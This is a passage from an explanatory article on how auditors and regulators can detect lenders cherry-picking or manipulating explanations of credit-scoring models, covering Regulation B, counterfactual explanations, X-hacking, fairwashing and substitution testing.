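In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, lenders may not leave out a principal reason, but they do not have to use any particular method to select the reasons. Two methods the commentary lists as acceptable are comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who narrowly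 passed, or among all applicants.

These two comparisons can produce letters that give different reasons for the same refusal. In the earlier example, the score is 3 × debt + 2 × postcode risk, and the refused applicant has a debt of 1 and a postcode risk of 3. Suppose people who narrowly passed have an average debt of 2 and an average postcode risk of 1, while the averages for all applicants are 0 and 3.

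| Compared with | Debt adds | Postcode adds | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who narrowly passed | −3 | 4 | Postcode |
| All applicants | 3 | 0 | Debt |

Either letter would follow an accepted method, and Regulation B does not require the lender to mention that the other comparison gives a different reason. A lender that wants to keep postcode out of its letters could run both comparisons and then adopt the one that does not list it.

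In both jurisdictions, the lender usually chooses the method, the comparison group and whether to mention a conflict between methods. Regulators can narrow that choice by asking direct questions. In the EU, Article 99 allows fines for companies that give an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If the authority asks for every method the lender ran on a refusal, a lender that ran several but reports only SHAP risks a fine.

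The amended Act also lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination rights obtain documentation kept under the Act, through the authority that supervises the system. But a lender can't hand over records of discarded runs if it never kept any. Before the lender starts, the regulator should therefore require it to log every explanation run, as the auditor's registered plan requires for changes to the analysis.

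## Checking an explanation that someone else has chosen

The auditor often receives a finished explanation from the lender instead of producing one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two such settings. In a cooperative setting, both sides want the most informative explanation, as when a company develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. A refused applicant could use a revealing explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender has a reason to supply one that nobody can contest.

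### Why explanations fail in adversarial settings

Post-hoc explanations are produced after a decision, usually for a model too complicated to read. Bordt and colleagues argue that they fail in adversarial settings such as lending, because the lender controls the explanation method, its settings, the exact boundary the model draws between approvals and refusals, and the reference data. Each allows several plausible choices. In the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. With this much choice, a lender can pick an explanation that suits it without lying.

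They also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. That is a fair answer to "why was I refused?", but narrower questions, such as whether the lender would have approved the same application with another postcode, have definite answers. This fits their advice that an examiner who can run the model on chosen inputs should ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions. An examiner needs that access even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model.

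Some lenders might go further and tamper with the model or the explanation to make a discriminatory system look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. One technique exploits the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP feed to a model. These inputs often look unlike any real applicant, so a lender can build a model that discriminates against real people but doesn't discriminate on the altered inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes two variants of a discriminatory model, one that fools SHAP and one that fools LIME, both with nearly the same predictions as the original. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), researchers rebuilt such deceptive systems, and their own method still identified gender as important in loan approvals. But a lender that knew about this method might be able to design a model to fool it too.

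### What counts as cherry-picking

A provider can cherry-pick by choosing among explanations that are all true, without tampering with any of them. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations, where the provider's models and methods produce a set of candidates and a rule ranks them. The provider cherry-picks if it reports any candidate other than the one ranked first by the rule it really uses. The definition assumes that the rule is sound, that it includes a way to break ties, and that the provider fixed it without regard to what the explanations say.

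In the loan example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job was refused a loan on an income of €25,000. Five sets of details would have got her the loan.

| Explanation | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
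| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, explanation 1 comes first and shows that gender mattered. Sending explanation 3 instead would be cherry-picking. However, the lender could look at the candidates and then announce that it ranks explanations by distance. It scales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the candidates is 0 and the highest is 1, and counts a change of gender or job as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Explanation 1 has a distance of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 and explanation 3 has a distance of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, so explanation 3 now comes first. An auditor who applies the announced rule will find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the lender leaves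 out the rule it actually used.

The lender also chooses the scaling. Here incomes span €10,000 and ages span five years. If the lender had used ranges of €200,000 and 50 years, perhaps because its customers vary that much, explanation 1 would have been the closest. A plan therefore has to fix the scale as well as the rule.

Taken literally, the definition does not count a lender as cherry-picking if its real rule was always to avoid mentioning gender and then to change as few features as possible. Explanations 2 and 3 tie for first under that rule, so the lender could follow it by sending whichever one its tie-break selected. Hinns and colleagues disallow this by requiring the rule to be sound, but they leave each field to decide what is sound. An auditor therefore has to judge whether the rule is sound, as well as whether the lender followed it.

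### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested how much an auditor could detect with different levels of access. They used census data on income and DiCE, a search method that replaces a person's features with values from other people, a few at a time, until the model's decision changes. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

With full access, the auditor has the models, methods, code, random seeds and stated rule. The provider had ten candidate explanations for each person. When it claimed to report the closest one, the auditor could see that this was sometimes untrue. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies among the first ten people but eight among the first hundred. Candidates often tie on the number of changes, so the provider could usually find a harmless one that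 tied for first. If 8% is typical, a random sample of ten people would contain no discrepancies 43% of the time, and the auditor would need to check 36 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

With partial access, the person checking lacks something, such as the seeds. The researchers ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran each search twice, once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones locked, and compared the average number of changes over 500 people. An exhaustive search could never do better with features locked, but in 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search found explanations with fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first set of changes that works, and locking some features can steer it away from pointless changes. An explanation with few changes is therefore poor evidence that the provider let all features change.

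Sometimes the auditor has only the explanations, for example when refused applicants pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if there are no restrictions on the models, the explanation methods or the ranking rule. Any explanation could then have come from some combination of model and method, so no general procedure can rule out that a better-ranked one was available.

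Few audits are that unrestricted. Even knowing what type of model the lender uses can help. Suppose the lender says its model is linear. It writes to a woman that she would have got the loan if she were a man, and to a man that he would have got it if he were a woman, with nothing else changed. In a linear model, changing gender from female to male moves everyone's score in the same direction, so the two letters cannot both describe the same linear model. The auditor would know that some part of the lender's account is wrong, but not which part.

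### Choosing a model for its explanation

A lender can also choose a model because of its explanation. Sharma and colleagues named this X-hacking, after p-hacking. The lender searches the Rashomon set for a model that supports the desired story. In a test on 23 datasets, the researchers looked for models that were more accurate than a standard random forest but did not rank the forest's top feature among their top three. An hour's search found no such model for about a third of the datasets, but for a similar share, almost every more accurate model met the condition.

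If nearly every better model ranks the features differently from the forest, a lender that reported the forest's explanation would be reporting the unusual one. The second result therefore does not mean that all those models were suspicious.

Sharma and colleagues found that redundancy among the features makes a dataset vulnerable to X-hacking. In simulations, they could reverse a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy if the feature overlapped with others, but not if its information appeared nowhere else. Postcode is likely to be vulnerable because house prices and income carry some of the same information. Sharma and colleagues do not show any case of X-hacking outside their experiments, so we don't know how common it is.

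The same freedom can change the decision as well as its explanation. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, trained thousands of models on each of several datasets and kept those whose error was within 1% of a reference model's. For 12.8% of 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit, at least one of these models gave the opposite decision. The same was true for 48.5% of 200 applicants in the German Credit dataset. Requiring the models to do well on several performance measures lowered these figures to 9.3% and 35.0%.

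Chou and colleagues also worked out what an auditor could catch with different kinds of disclosure. They compared a lender that edits a trained model's parameters directly with one that trains many ordinary models and keeps the most convenient one.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Convenient model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not caught | Not caught |
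| The above, plus permission to query the model | Not caught | Not caught |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Not caught |
| The above, plus a plan fixed in advance | Caught | Caught |

Rerunning the code for a convenient model only reproduces that model and reveals nothing about the rejected ones. The last row is too optimistic if the lender searched privately before writing the plan. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no regulatory setting that required a plan in advance.

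### Getting the plan and the code

The auditor should ask for the dated plan, the code, the seeds and a log of every run, then rerun the declared procedure. If the result does not match the lender's explanation, the lender's account of how it produced the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it matches, the procedure could have produced the explanation, but the lender may have tried and discarded others.

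Hinns and colleagues recommend choosing random seeds by a fixed policy, such as requiring providers to declare their seeds in advance or combine results over several seeds. They also want providers to state search limits as a number of steps, because a faster computer could find different explanations within the same time limit.

The lender should also keep every version of its model. Chou and colleagues point out that without dated versions, a lender could answer a complaint with a new model that supports its case. A stored copy of version 4.2 lets the auditor examine the model that refused the applicant.

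### Choosing the inputs and fixing the model

A lender that chooses which cases to show can avoid the eight in a hundred that would expose it. The auditor should therefore draw the cases at random, and only after the lender has committed to a model. If the lender knew the cases before committing, it could make a different model agree with the first one on every case the auditor checks.

In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much manipulation remains possible when an auditor checks only some decisions. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group of 1,000 applicants and 50% of another group of 1,000. To widen the gap, it could approve the 400 refused members of the first group and refuse the 500 approved members of the second. An auditor who checks 100 decisions can protect at most 100 of these 900 from being changed, so the lender could still widen the gap by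 80 percentage points (800/1,000). Checking 500 decisions would reduce this to 40 points.

This is a worst case, because it assumes a model flexible enough to memorise a separate decision for every applicant. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation, but larger samples did not eliminate it. The auditor should therefore keep checking random decisions after the audit, so the lender can't know which cases have to match.

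A hash of the model file doesn't show that the lender used that file to make or explain its decisions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. The lender publishes a code that commits it to one set of model weights, and sends each customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The lender and the customer each supply part of the random number that determines LIME's altered inputs, so the lender can't choose a number that gives a convenient explanation.

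On small neural networks, the proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half to create and about 0.12 seconds to check. Without a proof, customers could check an explanation only by comparing many decisions and explanations, which one person rarely has. But the proof doesn't show that LIME was a good choice of method, and a lender could still train its model to produce innocent-looking explanations before committing to it.

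### Rerunning the analysis over many models

To check for X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation histogram. An auditor with access to the data trains many reasonable models, calculates the same explanation for each, and finds where the lender's reported value falls in the distribution.

Suppose the auditor trains 200 models at least as accurate as version 4.2, and postcode is among the three most important features in 190 of them. If the lender reports that postcode is not in the top three for version 4.2, its result matches only 5% of the models. The report may accurately describe an unusual model, but the auditor has reason to ask how the lender chose it. An honest lender could also get such a result about one time in 20. If one lender in 20 searched for a convenient model and always found one, about half of the lenders with results this unusual would be honest.

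A result in the middle of the distribution suggests that the lender's choice of model made little difference to the explanation. It doesn't show that the lender had no other models to choose from, or that the chosen model treats people fairly.

The distribution also depends on how the auditor builds the models. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared two automated model-building tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each dataset, they found the feature that the largest share of near-best models rank among the most important. Their "explanation hackability" score is the share of near-best models that don't rank it there. With a small tolerance for error, the score was close to zero for most datasets with AutoGluon but considerably higher with H2O. Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design, which capped H2O at 20 models and measured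 importance differently for some of them.

A score of zero rules out manipulation only for the feature that all the models agree on, although Woźnica and colleagues say it leaves no room to manipulate the story. If all ten models have income in their top three but only five include postcode, the score is zero, yet the lender can still choose whether postcode appears. The auditor should calculate the share of models that have postcode in their top three, using more than one tool.

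### Testing the decision directly

The most informative step is substitution, as in the registered plan. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses this test using pairs of applications that differ only in the sensitive feature. A single pair with different decisions proves that the model uses the feature. If 5% of all possible pairs would receive different decisions, 59 random pairs would include at least one such pair 95% of the time. Finding none in 59 is therefore good evidence that the share is below 5%, but the model could still use the feature in rare cases.

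Changing the gender in an application leaves proxies for gender unchanged, so the test misses discrimination that works through them. The auditor has to test suspected proxies separately.

In the loan example, an auditor could also miss the effect of gender by changing only the woman's gender. If the lender is right that no single change would have got her the loan, the model would still refuse the application. But explanation 1 shows that the model approves a man aged 30 with a temporary job and an income of €28,000. The auditor can submit a woman with exactly the same details, and if the model refuses her, gender decided the outcome.

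Explanations can therefore still be useful to an examiner who can query the model, although Bordt and colleagues call them useless in that case. *XAudit* gives other examples. For a linear model, one closest counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses a feature, because the smallest change that alters the decision involves every feature with a nonzero weight. For a decision tree trained on credit data, an auditor who saw the path behind each decision needed 17 queries on average to discover that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 176 for random testing. Both results assume that the lender's answers are truthful. In an adversarial audit, the auditor can use an explanation to choose what to test, but the evidence should come from the model's decisions.

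If the lender answers every query with a model other than the one it uses for real decisions, an auditor cannot detect this from queries alone, however many they send. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer in the lender's place. An auditor who has records of real decisions can also include those applications among the queries and check that the answers match the records.

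### Searching for a better-ranked alternative

Finally, the auditor can look for an explanation that the lender's own rule would have ranked higher. Finding one proves that the lender's explanation breaks the stated rule, though the lender may have searched poorly rather than chosen it deliberately. Clearing the lender is much harder, because the auditor would have to check every candidate.

When the lender claims to have sent the closest counterfactual, the auditor can test the claim with a method from *XAudit*, trying random applications that are closer to the original than the lender's counterfactual. If one of them gets a different decision from the original, the claim is false, and the auditor can repeat the search within the smaller distance. In the loan example, explanation 3 is at a distance of 1.025. Changing only the woman's job to a permanent one is a distance of 1, so if the model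 would have approved that application, explanation 3 was not the closest. Finding nothing closer is weak evidence for the lender's claim, especially with many features, because random samples can easily miss a small group of approvals.

This search can't catch a lender that chose its rule afterwards, since explanation 3 beats the other four candidates under the announced rule. The auditor should also rank the candidates by other sensible rules and compare the results over many letters. Suppose gender appears in the first-ranked explanation for 40 of 100 refused applicants when the auditor counts changes, and for 35 when she measures distance, but in none of the lender's letters. That pattern would be hard to explain unless the lender had excluded gender.

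The lender might reply that it left out gender because applicants can't be expected to change it. That is a reasonable rule for letters that advise people how to get a loan next time. But under that rule no letter would mention gender, so the lender could not cite the letters as evidence that its model doesn't use gender.
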